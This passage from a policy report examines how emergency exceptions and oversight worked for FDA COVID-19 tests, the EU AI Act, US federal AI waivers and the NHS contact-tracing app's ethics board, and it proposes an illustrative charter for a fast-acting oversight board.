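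| Notice only | Antibody tests from 16 March 2020 | Validation, notice and information for users | 164 commercial tests on the market by the end of April, many of poor quality |
| Notice, then a request within 10 business days | Commercial antibody tests from 4 May 2020 | Validation and notice | 268 removed from the list by July 2021 |

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Less review probably led to more bad tests reaching patients, but the figures in the table can't show how much difference each rule made.

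The rules covered different products and sellers. A hospital laboratory using its own test is in a different position from a company selling one to strangers, and some antibody tests came from overseas manufacturers whose products the FDA later told border officials to detain. The checks also differed, since a government laboratory tested many of the antibody products. Removal from the list does not prove that a test was bad, because the FDA removed some tests for problems the manufacturer had not fixed in time and others because the manufacturer had missed the application deadline. GAO does not give separate figures for the two groups.

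The share of requests with faults was about the same in both groups, at 66% for the laboratories' diagnostic tests and roughly two-thirds for the antibody tests. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% of all submissions needed revisions. These figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence. But hurried developers could plausibly have made mistakes at a similar rate under every rule, with the rule mainly determining whether a reviewer saw the mistakes before patients got their results.

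Nobody knows how many patients got a wrong result from an unreviewed test, partly because the least reviewed tests also had the weakest monitoring. The FDA received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests by the end of 2021, but by the end of that September it had identified only five reports about tests it had allowed without authorisation. FDA officials suggested that the number was low because few people were using these tests. GAO offers another explanation, that until November 2021 the FDA had not clearly told the developers of these tests that they had to report problems. Developers of authorised tests were told in their authorisation letters, which the other developers did not receive.

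The antibody policy is easier to judge than the diagnostic one. Diagnostic tests were urgently needed, so a faulty one that found most infections may still have been better than none. Waiting another month for antibody tests would have done less harm, so the review-time rule would have allowed them a longer review. The FDA gave them the shortest review of all because it didn't have enough reviewers. It could instead have saved reviewers' time by asking a government laboratory to test a few antibody products and keeping the rest off the market until later.

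### Why the exception lasted until November 2021

At the end of September 2021, the FDA was still allowing 370 tests that it had not reviewed, alongside 412 that it had authorised. Laboratories had developed 285 of the 370 and commercial manufacturers the other 85. The FDA did not track whether these tests were in use, so some may not have been. GAO looked at the websites for 25 of the unreviewed commercial diagnostic tests and found at least five that appeared to be for sale.

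FDA officials said they had been worried about unreviewed tests since the spring of 2020. By that autumn, with nearly 300 tests authorised, they believed the risks of the exception had begun to outweigh its benefits, but the exception continued for another year.

Much of that year has a legal explanation. On 19 August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that the FDA could no longer require advance review of tests that laboratories developed for their own use, unless it first made a formal rule. In October the FDA said it would also stop reviewing laboratories' voluntary requests. The department withdrew its policy on 15 November 2021, and the FDA said the same day that it expected tests to be authorised before use. The policy probably explains why so many of the laboratories' tests stayed on the list, but it doesn't explain why the 85 commercial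 tests did.

The commercial tests were delayed partly by a backlog at the FDA, which received nearly 3,400 requests for COVID-19 tests between February 2020 and December 2021. The agency increased the number of staff working on them from 60 to 180 within a year of March 2020, but the average review time still grew from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days in December 2021. Of the commercial diagnostic tests on the list in November 2021, 65% had been there for at least a year. Moving staff to COVID-19 work also slowed reviews of other diagnostic devices. In March 2020 the division that reviews microbiology devices had only two people left to work on anything other than COVID-19.

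The FDA had also never said what would end the exception. GAO recommended that it set such conditions for future emergencies, and found that it had only partly done so by February 2025. Even a crude condition might have helped. If the FDA had announced at the start that the exception would end after 200 tests were authorised, the condition would have been met in August 2020, 15 months before the agency acted. A better condition would use the number of tests laboratories could run each day, since 200 authorised products are little help if factories can't make enough of them.

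### Emergency exceptions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency-call, dispatch and emergency patient triage software as high-risk, so these systems will need a conformity assessment before sale once that part of the law applies.

Under the Act, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, may authorise a specific system before its assessment is complete (activeMind.legal, *Article 46*). It may do so only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting people's lives and health. The authorisation applies only in the authority's own country and for a limited period while the assessment continues.

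Police and civil protection authorities may put a system into service without waiting for that permission if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They still have to request it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 130* explains, and the Act requires them to do so during or just after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard its results. That remedy is suitable for a list of suspects or a damage map that nobody has acted on yet, but it does little if an ambulance has already gone to the wrong patient.

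The European exception is stricter than the American one. The regulator may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, which include good data, accuracy and human oversight. The exception therefore postpones the formal assessment without lowering the standard, whereas the FDA may accept a product that only *may* work. The stricter rule protects the public from weak systems, but it could also make the exception hard to use for a new model in an unfamiliar disaster, when there is little evidence that it meets any standard. A regulator under pressure might refuse a useful system or stretch the meaning of "accuracy", and there is no record yet to show which is more likely.

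None of this is required yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency-call software and similar uses, because the technical standards and national authorities that providers would depend on were late. A European ambulance service can therefore start using call-triage software in December 2026 without an assessment under the Act, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

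Systems already in service on that date generally stay outside the new rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One lawful sale before December 2027 extends this treatment to later copies of the same model. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before then and leave the design unchanged, even if monitoring reveals a fault that needs a major change. The 2030 deadline limits this problem for public ambulance services, but it is more than three and a half years away.

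### Monitoring and incident reports in Europe

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing performance data under a written monitoring plan. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them too, and if they find a serious risk, they must tell the provider and suspend use. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. The amended law makes the template voluntary so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

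Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the regulator as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no more than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The regulator has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

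These limits are long for an epidemic, though they may suit ordinary products. If a provider took the full 15 days and a regulator then took the full seven, 22 days would pass, and cases that doubled every three days would have grown about 160-fold. The CDC's faulty test took 16 days to repair, which was slow enough to damage the American response. An emergency authorisation should therefore probably require faster reporting as a condition, perhaps within a day, and the authoriser should accept that the first reports will contain mistakes.

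The provider may also never learn of a death that follows a missed emergency. If software gives a stroke patient low priority, the family may know only that the ambulance was late. The 15 days begin when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so the rule depends on someone comparing the software's decisions with what happened to the patients.

A company that sells emergency-call software presumably has no duty to report under the AI Act until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both monitoring and incident reporting, and the 2026 amendments did not directly postpone the two articles that impose these duties. But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the part of the Act that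 classifies systems as high-risk.

### Waivers in American federal agencies

In the United States, by contrast, a federal agency that wants to use a system can excuse itself from some of the rules. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out this arrangement in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It covered "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep a person in a position to intervene, offer people a way to appeal, and ask users and the public for feedback.

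An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system, but only if the officer found in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer had to track waivers and report them to OMB.

An emergency is a much better reason to waive some practices than others. In a disaster, it is easier to argue for skipping several weeks of testing than for skipping monitoring or appeals, which can happen while the system is running. The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the system. This makes a quick decision possible, but by Bovens's definition the officer is a poor substitute for a forum unless OMB or somebody else questions the decision and can act on it. To do so, an outsider would need at least the system's name, the practice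 waived, the reason and the date the waiver ends.

The memorandum applied only to federal agencies, so a city fire department that uses AI on emergency calls, as Seattle's does, would not have needed a waiver.

### Choices for the person who authorises

An authoriser can start by approving a narrower use than the one requested. A regional health service might want software to identify callers with a new disease. The authoriser could allow it in two call centres, for adults, in languages it has been tested in. A narrow scope reduces both the harm from a fault and the benefit, so it makes most sense when the people it excludes still have a tolerable alternative. The FDA's exceptions for unreviewed tests covered certain laboratories and never extended to tests people could take at home.

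According to GAO, FDA officials concluded in 2020 that in a future outbreak the government should authorise a small number of well-validated tests and use contract manufacturers to make many more of each. Reviewers would have fewer applications to read, but the approach would be risky if the chosen products shared a fault, as the United States found when it depended on the CDC's test alone. Choosing three or four products from unrelated developers seems a reasonable compromise.

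The FDA had to keep changing the evidence it asked for as conditions changed. When patient samples were scarce, it accepted tests that developers had checked mostly on artificial samples. By May 2020 patient samples were easier to get, and the FDA began to recommend using them instead. Some developers who had already applied under the old instructions had to repeat their experiments. About two-thirds of the developers who answered the inspectors' survey found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt to the changing requirements. An authoriser can raise the standard with less disruption by announcing the next standard together with the current one and giving existing applicants a deadline for meeting it.

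Developers also tend to choose evidence that favours them, so independent testing is valuable. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment* suggests that the government set up capacity for such testing before the next outbreak. For call-triage software, this could be a set of old recorded calls that developers have never seen, with the patients' diagnoses attached. The software could process thousands of them overnight. Old calls would not include the new disease, but they would show whether the software fails on bad phone lines or strong accents.

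Conditions should be ones the operator can meet while busy. For the call centres, these might be a daily count of callers the software missed who later tested positive, a named person who can switch it off, and a report within a day of any suspected death. The authoriser should put the conditions in a letter even if the permission is informal, because the FDA received few reports about tests whose developers had no letter.

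The authoriser can choose the expiry date by estimating how long it will take to gather enough evidence to judge the software. Suppose the software would be acceptable if it missed fewer than 5% of cases. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of getting through 60 confirmed cases without a miss would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. Sixty cases without a miss would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. If there is one miss, the operator needs about 93 cases for equally strong evidence. At six confirmed cases a day, collecting 60 to 93 cases takes 10 to 16 days, so permission for three weeks would leave some time to study the results. Three days would be too short to gather this evidence, while permission "until the emergency ends" could last for years.

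An expiry date has little effect if renewal is automatic, so the authoriser also has to decide what happens if the date arrives and nobody has acted. During the FDA's exception, a test stayed on the list until the agency reviewed it, so the agency's backlog kept weak tests in use. If permission instead lapsed unless the regulator renewed it, the same backlog would take good systems out of use.

Under its November 2021 policy, the FDA stopped adding tests to its lists. Developers who had applied before February 2021 had 45 days to say whether they still wanted a review. If they did not reply, the FDA intended to decline their request and expected them to stop offering the test. The number of unreviewed tests fell from 370 at the end of September 2021 to 68 by 11 April 2022. GAO does not say how many of these tests dropped out because their developers did not reply and how many the FDA reviewed,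 so the non-reply rule may explain only part of the drop.

For the call centres, a similar rule could end permission after three weeks unless the operator submits its count of missed cases. If the operator submits the count on time, permission would continue for another week while the authoriser decides, so that a delay of a few days would not end it. Any further extension would need a senior official's signature and a published reason. The rule would work only if the authoriser had people free to read the figures within that week, which the FDA did not have for much of 2020.

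## Setting up an oversight board that can keep pace

A regulator with no time to read a weekly count of missed cases could pass that work to an oversight board, which reviews a system and may advise on it, set conditions for it or stop it. But the board could add another delay, or have so little power that its advice changes nothing. Whether it avoids these problems depends largely on choices its founders make in the first few days, usually in a hurry.

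The ethics board for the first NHS contact-tracing app is the best-documented example. NHSX, the health service's technology unit, set it up in spring 2020, when work on the app had already begun. The NHSx Ethics Advisory Board's *Report on the work of the Ethics Advisory Group to NHSx* (2020) includes the board's letters and minutes, and is frank about what went wrong. Members met weekly from 2 April to 18 June and once more in July. (The report counts 12 meetings, but its schedule and minutes record 13.)

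### Choosing the members

NHSX had no time for open recruitment, so it invited people from two public data bodies (the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the National Data Guardian's panel) and from the networks of its own staff and the first members. Eight people came to the first meeting. Two lay members and the director of Privacy International, a campaign group, joined two weeks later. A professor of law and technology joined on 30 April, six days after the board had sent its main advice. All the members were unpaid.

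The board later judged that this method had produced a less diverse group than open recruitment would have. It also left the board without a phone engineer or an epidemiologist as a member, although several came as guests. The app's worst fault was technical, and members felt that their ethical advice could have been more precise if they had been more confident in their understanding of the technology.

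A government can avoid the rush by recruiting members before a crisis. The UK's Moral and Ethical Advisory Group, which advised ministers and officials on health emergencies, first met in October 2019, before the pandemic. Its members included lawyers, bioethicists, people from health regulators, and faith and community leaders. Because they were already in place, they could meet eight times between 10 March and 22 April 2020, according to the *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Jonathan Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2024) to the UK's pandemic inquiry. Montgomery co-chaired this group and also chaired the app's board, so much of the evidence about both comes from one person.

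A standing group may lack the right specialists when a crisis arrives. The health department now plans to convene a group for each crisis and keeps a directory of ethics experts. Montgomery worries about who would choose experts from the directory, since the government has a chief scientific adviser but no equivalent for ethics. One compromise is to appoint the chair and most members in advance and leave a few places open for people who know the particular system.

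### Advice, conditions and vetoes

The app's ethics board could only give advice, and its terms of reference left the project's governing board "free to act on it at their discretion". Montgomery attended the governing board's meetings as an observer, which let him raise concerns while the developers could still act on them. He also spoke directly to Gould, the head of NHSX.

The ethics board gave formal advice three times. On 24 April, at least ten days before the Isle of Wight trial began, it wrote to the health secretary giving the app conditional support and setting out six principles: value, impact, security and privacy, accountability, transparency and control. In an appendix, it asked for a risk register with thresholds that could lead to the app's suspension or withdrawal. The government promised in May to monitor such thresholds. The board also emailed on 18 May about centralised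 and decentralised designs, and on 11 June about how long to keep users' data and who should govern its use.

For *Bringing ethics into governance*, Samuel and Lucivero (2021) approached 26 people who had developed or governed the app, advised on it or sat on the board, and interviewed the eight who agreed. Some said the board had real influence. One said the developers had seen no problem with letting users report their own symptoms, which could set off false alerts, until the board raised it. Another said that people were pressing the developers to collect location, age, ethnicity and medical conditions, and that the board helped shift opinion about what was acceptable.

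Others described decisions that went around the board. One interviewee said the project had planned how to evaluate a field test of the two designs, but the results went straight to the health secretary and the head of the test and trace programme, who announced a figure, presumably the 4% detection rate on iPhones, before anyone had followed the plan. Another called the governance of the switch "very murky" and said nobody had written the usual submission setting out risks and legal advice. This is hard to reconcile with Gould's account, in which he and the second app's manager formally advised the health secretary three days before the decision. But the minutes do suggest the board was not kept informed. On 11 June it heard a presentation on the advantages of analysing centralised data, and a week later the government dropped the centralised design.

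The study had eight anonymous interviewees, so it can't show how common either view was, but it is evidence that both things happened. One interviewee thought the members' only real power was to resign, and some members did threaten to.

Officials who asked the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group for advice had to consider it but could reject it. Montgomery could trace the group's influence on two documents: an ethical framework for social care and guidance on attending deathbeds and funerals. Most discussions were exploratory, so their effect is unknown. Members got little feedback, and some felt they were giving advice "into a vacuum".

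Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of case decision, all of which Meta must carry out. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding. In a 2025 case about the conflict in Syria, described in its *Multiple Case Decision*, the Board ordered Meta to restore two posts and recommended a change to the company's crisis rules. Meta had to restore the posts but could decline the rule change, which might have affected far more people.

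An oversight board can have the power to set conditions, which is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. It could allow a contact-tracing app only on phones where tests had shown that it worked, or allow an aid-targeting program only if staff telephoned a sample of the families it rejected. Conditions are often more useful than a refusal because the work continues while the operator fixes the problem. But they need some sanction behind them, or the operator can treat them as advice.

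### Access to data

The ethics board's most serious weakness was that it could not make NHSX share its evidence. Members had read that Apple's operating system would stop the app from working in the background, as seemed to have happened in Singapore, so they asked for technical data from a test at an air force base and from the Isle of Wight. The developers told them in general terms that they had found a solution, but did not explain how it worked or provide the data, and the problem had not in fact been solved.

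The minutes for 30 April record board members asking what proportion of phones would support the app and mentioning reports that people would have to keep their phones unlocked with the app open. The government abandoned the design seven weeks later for much the same reason.

The board also struggled to get routine documents. It had to ask repeatedly for the updated data protection assessment and started a log of unanswered questions. In one briefing, NHSX said it expected the app to run on Android 6 and iOS 10.3 or later, but the pilot version needed Android 8 and iOS 13, which excluded many older phones. Some of this was probably confusion rather than concealment, because the app was changing from week to week. But one of Samuel and Lucivero's interviewees said people were given misleading information about the technical problem.

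Clinical trials have a better arrangement, the data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who review a trial's results while it is running. They normally see which patients received which treatment, while the people running the trial do not. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It usually cannot give orders, but a trial's leaders would find it hard to defend giving patients a drug after the only people who had seen the data advised against it.

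RECOVERY, a large British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, had a data monitoring committee, whose work Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) describe in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. Researchers analysed the data as it came in, so they could drop a treatment as soon as it proved ineffective, as they did with hydroxychloroquine. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* reports that the trial took 98 days to establish that dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients by a third. The trial was fast for several reasons, including a shared data platform, but close independent monitoring evidently did not prevent that speed.

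The trial committee model only partly suits automated systems. A trial has a comparison group and an outcome that is easy to count, such as deaths within a month, so a committee can answer a narrow question from one table of figures. The app had neither, and its ethics board considered questions ranging from Bluetooth to equality law. A board for an automated system could still use the model for outcomes that can be counted, such as missed cases, and ask a statistician independent of the operator to prepare the figures. Setting the statistical threshold for stopping is a separate problem.

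When a private company supplies the system, the contract has to include the right to see data. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tells aid organisations to secure a right to audit when they buy a system, and to ensure that right lasts while the system is in use and after the contract ends. An agency that asks for this during an emergency has little bargaining power.

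### Deadlines

Neither the ethics board nor NHSX had a deadline for responding to the other. Board members worked quickly anyway because they expected the launch at any moment. They agreed their main letter within three weeks of first meeting, but later regretted not knowing how much time they had, since they could have made the advice clearer. An operator should therefore give a board its realistic launch date as well as its target date.

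Research ethics committees, which must approve most medical studies before they begin, give a better idea of how fast a group can review something properly. They have repeatedly had to work under the pressure of an epidemic. During the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's (WHO) ethics committee gave its first decision on a study in a median of 5 working days, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. Final approval took 16.5 working days, or more than three weeks. Applicants took a median of 7 working days to reply to the committee's comments, which accounted for much of that time.

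Some studies went to two members instead of the whole committee, for instance because they posed minimal risk to participants. The pair gave a first decision in a median of 4 working days, compared with 6 for the full committee. The median times to final approval were almost the same, at 17 and 18, though the averages differed more, at 14 and 18.8. A smaller panel therefore saves little time if the applicant still takes a week to answer, so deadlines have to apply to applicants as well as reviewers.

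Dutch ethics committees sped up far more. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* reports a median review time of 10.5 days for 28 COVID-19 studies in 2020, compared with 98 days for 443 ordinary studies in the same months of 2019. The committees turned down two of the 28 and none of the 443, so they had not begun to approve everything, though two refusals are too few to prove much.

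Reviews elsewhere were slower. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* found that review of new COVID-19 studies at a large research programme in Kenya took about 11 weeks. Researchers there wrote broad applications covering many questions so that later changes would take less time. An operator could similarly apply once for a range of thresholds or districts. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* describes a committee of the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières that took more than 30 days. It also cites critics who called reviews of 24 to 44 days counterproductive for studying a new disease.

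An expedited review can take longer than an ordinary one. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that before the pandemic, expedited reviews took a median of 15.5 working days and ordinary reviews took 9.5. During the pandemic, the expedited median fell to 9.5 days, while the ordinary one rose to 11. In an international survey, *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*, more than half of the respondents also reported an increase in applications. A board that promises fast answers therefore needs spare members as well as a fast procedure.

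Meta's Oversight Board can expedite reviews in "exceptional situations with urgent real-world consequences". On 22 August 2024, after Venezuela's disputed election of 28 July, the board announced expedited reviews of two cases. Del Valle reported the outcome on 5 September in *Meta Oversight Board okays calls for violence against Venezuelan ‘colectivos’*. Two weeks is quick for a written ruling by an international panel, but the decision came more than five weeks after the vote, when it was probably most useful as guidance for similar posts. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the board argues that taking only individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI, and that an oversight body should be able to issue guidance before harm spreads.

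### Whether the ethics board slowed the app

There is no sign that the board delayed the project. The project never had to wait for the board's permission, and the main letter reached the health secretary before the trial. The board blames the repeated postponements on technical problems. This explanation suits its members, but Gould and the second app's manager, who had more reason to blame the board, did not do so either.

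The board did take up some of the developers' time. NHSX staff gave four long briefings on top of the weekly meetings, answered questions and prepared documents, all under great pressure. Nobody measured how many hours this took. The board also asked for changes that required new work. It accepted that alerts based on reported symptoms would reach people sooner, but it wanted the developers to build test results into the app as well. It doubted an app that relied only on self-reporting, which had also been the main worry in focus groups.

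All this shows that an advisory board can work alongside a fast project. It is only weak evidence that a board with a veto could do the same, because an advisory board can't delay a project that is free to ignore it.

### When nobody answers

An oversight board with real power needs a rule for what happens when somebody misses a deadline, because the deadline means little without one. The ethics board had no such rule and did not need one, since the project could go ahead whether or not the board replied.

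If the board has a backlog, treating its silence as approval would let weak systems through, while treating it as refusal would keep good ones out. For most emergencies, it seems best to let a system make a limited start while it waits for review, for example in one district and only for actions that staff can reverse. A program that suggests which streets to survey first could begin this way, but one that removes families from an aid list should wait for the board's answer, because a family may go hungry before anyone corrects the list.

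The board also needs a rule for when an operator doesn't respond. If it asks for test results and gets none, it could treat the operator's claim as unproven and forbid any expansion of the system until the results arrive. This gives the operator a reason to reply quickly, while people already using the system can keep using it.

### Publication

The public did not learn that the ethics board existed until 24 April, three weeks after it first met. Its letter, dated the same day, came out some weeks later because officials wanted to publish it with the government's reply. Members presented their principles at a press briefing before the letter was available, and no newspaper reported them. The delay also hurt NHSX, which critics accused of ignoring ethical problems that the board was discussing.

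Ministers had to clear summaries of the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group's meetings, which caused long delays. Montgomery still defends some secrecy, because officials are more willing to bring an unfinished policy to a private meeting and journalists had already tried to get members' views to criticise the government. Montgomery thinks private advice and public criticism are both necessary, but that it is unrealistic to expect one group to provide both.

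This is a good argument for keeping discussions private, but it does not justify hiding a board's decisions, let alone its existence. If a board can impose conditions on a system, the people who use the system need to know those conditions. Publishing each decision after a fixed period of two or three days would give officials time to prepare a reply and stop them from delaying publication until the decision no longer mattered.

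### How long a board should last

The app's ethics board ended because the project it advised ended. Its last meeting was on 9 July 2020, 11 weeks before the second app's national launch. The second team used the six principles and recorded how it had followed each one, but the board no longer existed to question that record. The new design stored records only on phones, so researchers could no longer use central data to check how many alerts were false. Board members had said that such questions needed further discussion.

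The Moral and Ethical Advisory Group faded out more slowly. It held 29 meetings about COVID-19, the last in April 2021, and turned to a few other subjects. In early 2022 its members kept dates free for meetings, but civil servants cancelled them because they had no questions to bring. The health department stood the group down that October. If a board can meet only when officials have a question, its work can easily end without anyone deciding that it should.

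It would be safer to keep a board in place for as long as the system is in use and for a few months afterwards, instead of tying it to a team or a version of the software, so that the operator could not end oversight by redesigning the product. For urgent work, the ethics board itself suggested instead giving a group a specific task and a time limit. That suits a question such as whether children should use an app, but a one-off group will have disbanded by the time the app starts to fail.

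### How affected people can take part at speed

The ethics board did not have time for public consultations or a citizens' jury, so it relied on a few days of focus groups and telephone interviews that a research company ran for NHSX in early April. Most participants said they would at least consider using the app. Their main worry was its reliance on self-reported symptoms, which was one of the app's main weaknesses. The board raised this with the developers, who later changed the design.

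The board's members avoided recommending how to balance privacy against public health because they saw that as a choice for the public and its elected representatives. They thought they could have been more explicit if they had been able to consult more widely. Some of this work can be done years ahead. A British committee that began in 2006 produced an ethical framework for pandemics in 2007, and the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group adopted it. When the group considered writing new principles in April 2020, members disagreed about whether to allocate scarce treatment by lottery, whether to give children extra weight, and much else. Montgomery concluded that they could not have settled these questions in time.

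During a crisis, people can contribute information that experts lack. In Sudan, volunteers in the Emergency Response Rooms, a community-run aid network with more than 26,000 responders, have been using chatbots such as ChatGPT during the war. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people in the network and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 49 had used generative AI for this work, and 63% agreed that they could not rely on it in urgent situations without human review.

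The volunteers had no formal board. The user, the wider team or a responsible colleague checked the output, depending on the task. One person might have an internet connection, another might know the area, and a third might approve the report. A volunteer inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre without a tape measure sent photographs to Google's Gemini, which helped assess whether shadows would fall on the panels. The volunteer then discussed the answer with the engineer. Another volunteer would not let AI decide what a project should be, because the software lacked the volunteers' first-hand knowledge of what people needed.

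Such checking adds little bureaucracy, and local people can spot errors that a distant expert would miss, such as last week's prices or a message in a language recipients do not speak. But Ali and colleagues did not measure how quickly the volunteers checked information or how many mistakes they caught, and most of the evidence is self-reported. The network's members also recruited the sample, which leaves out many people in the most dangerous places. In some areas carrying a phone could lead to arrest or death, so even asking a colleague for a second opinion was risky.

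Such checks also leave out most of the people who receive aid, because the volunteers speak for them. McElhinney and colleagues argue that people have a right to know when automation affects decisions about them, to understand how it does so, and to contest the result. They require aid organisations to involve communities throughout a system's life, but the independent audits meant to verify this are still only planned.

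A board could give affected people a real role without slowing its work. Some members would come from the affected groups, with pay, interpreters and training before the emergency. Community organisations could agree beforehand to telephone 30 or 40 people within a day and report what they say. These calls would not amount to a vote, but if six people said they never received the message telling them to register, the board would learn of a problem that the operator's statistics may not show.

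### The charge of legitimacy without power

Critics call it "ethics washing" when an organisation makes a show of ethics to avoid regulation or accountability. This criticism has some merit in the case of the app's ethics board (EAB). In its reply to the board's letter, the government told the public that "continued oversight by the EAB is crucial", but the board described its own role as advising on the app, "not to oversee it". Readers of the government's reply could reasonably have believed that somebody independent had the power to stop the app.

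The board may also have weakened outside criticism. Several members were experts who would normally have commented to journalists. After joining, they had to keep internal papers confidential, and a code of conduct adopted late in the board's life barred them from publicly contradicting its advice. A government that recruits its best-informed critics and then withholds the data from them can face less scrutiny than it would with no board.

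However, interviewees credited the board with improving the design, and Samuel and Lucivero conclude that it had more influence on individuals than on how the organisation made decisions. A powerless board can still be useful to developers who want advice, but it is misleading for officials to present it as a safeguard. They could avoid this by publishing exactly what the board can and cannot do.

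A board can hold an operator to account, in Bovens's sense, without a veto. In many cases it would be enough if the operator had to answer each recommendation publicly within two days and the board could say publicly when it had asked for data and not received it. If an operator refuses even these terms, experts should probably decline to join the board.

A board's power also depends on who funds it and appoints its members. Meta alone funds its Oversight Board, through a trust, and chose many of the first members. One of them, writing in Just Security, says that this has not compromised the board's independence, but would prefer an industry-wide fund. A public board could avoid the same doubt if a parliament or an audit office paid for it from a budget the operator does not control.

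### The charge that a veto costs lives

The opposite complaint is that a board with a veto will cause deaths by being too cautious. Members may refuse too often because they may face blame for approving a system that goes wrong, while nobody can name the people who died because a system started late.

The harm from wrongly refusing to let a system run depends mainly on how long the refusal lasts. Suppose that a working system saves 10 lives a day, that a serious fault would kill 200 people before anyone noticed it, and that a one-day pause lets reviewers find half of such faults. If *p* is the chance of a fault, the pause saves *p* × 0.5 × 200 lives on average and loses (1 − *p*) × 10. It saves more lives than it loses if *p* is above about 9%, or more than one faulty system for every ten sound ones.

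If the pause lasts ten days and the reviewers find no more than they would have found in one, the expected loss rises to (1 − *p*) × 100 lives, and *p* has to be above 50% to justify the pause. (These figures are invented, like those in the review-time rule.) The danger comes mainly from a board's power to stop a system indefinitely. A short pause that ends unless the board finds a problem keeps most of the benefit.

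There is also an objection of principle. The ethics board thought that politicians, whom voters can remove, should make the decisions about the app. A minister could be allowed to overrule a board's refusal, provided the minister does so in writing and publishes the reasons. This would limit the harm an overcautious board can do and make it easier to hold a minister accountable later for ignoring a good warning.

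### An illustrative charter

The charter below is for systems that can wait hours or days before starting, such as a contact-tracing app, a program for choosing who receives aid, or new software for sorting emergency calls. It cannot help with individual earthquake alerts. Its numbers are guesses that a drill could improve.

1. The board has 12 paid members, recruited openly before any emergency. Four are technical experts, four have worked in the kind of emergency concerned, and four come from groups that the system is likely to affect. Operators and regulators attend to answer questions but do not vote.
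2. Three members, one from each group, are on duty every week. They answer an application within 24 hours. They can allow the system, allow it with conditions, or hold it back until the full board meets.
3. If they miss the deadline, the operator may start in one district, but not with decisions that could deprive anyone of aid, care or liberty.
4. The full board reviews every application within a week, or within three days if the duty panel has held the system back.
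5. The duty panel's permission lasts ten days and the full board's lasts four weeks. Permission lapses if nobody renews it. If the full board cannot meet, the duty panel can renew it once, for one week.
6. The operator supplies test results, error counts and complaints within a day of a request. Until it does, it may not extend the system to more people.
7. The responsible minister may overrule the board in writing.
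8. The board publishes its membership and powers on the first day. It publishes each decision, and any minister's reasons for overruling it, within two days, leaving out only details that would put people in danger.
9. The board continues until three months after the system shuts down.

Most research ethics committees take longer than 24 hours to answer, even for low-risk studies. But the duty panel has an easier question because it decides only whether the system is safe enough to use for ten days under stated conditions. It can decide from a few pages if the operator has prepared them. The week allowed for a full review is close to the 6 working days WHO's full committee typically took to give its first decision on an Ebola study.

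The charter would fail if the board received too many applications. The FDA received about five requests a day to review COVID-19 tests, and three people could not review five systems a day for long. The charter suits a government with a handful of important systems. A busier government would need several panels, or a rule that sends only the riskiest systems to the board.

The sixth rule might have mattered most for the NHS app. When members asked on 30 April whether the app worked on a locked phone, the developers would have had until 1 May to hand over whatever results they had. The board would probably still have allowed the Isle of Wight trial, since a small trial was a sensible way to learn more. But it could have required the team, as a condition, to count how many contacts the app missed between iPhones. The team could have started counting on the first day of the trial without postponing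 it.

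## Monitoring a system in use and deciding when to stop it

A board can get error counts within a day only if the operator has been keeping them. Evidence disappears quickly in an emergency because suppliers update models, sensors overwrite old readings, and officials forget why they dismissed alerts.

### What to record and what to measure

A useful log entry contains the inputs the system received, the version of the model, its output, what a person did in response, and the outcome. Suppose a street floods and nobody there got a warning. If the log shows that the river gauge stopped sending readings at midnight, the gauge or its connection needs repair. If the readings arrived and the system still rated the risk as low, the model is probably at fault. If the system raised an alert and the duty officer dismissed it, a better model would not have helped. Investigators need the version number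 because a recent update may have caused the fault or already fixed it.

The log should also include cases where the system did nothing, or at least a random sample of them, because these cases include the system's misses.

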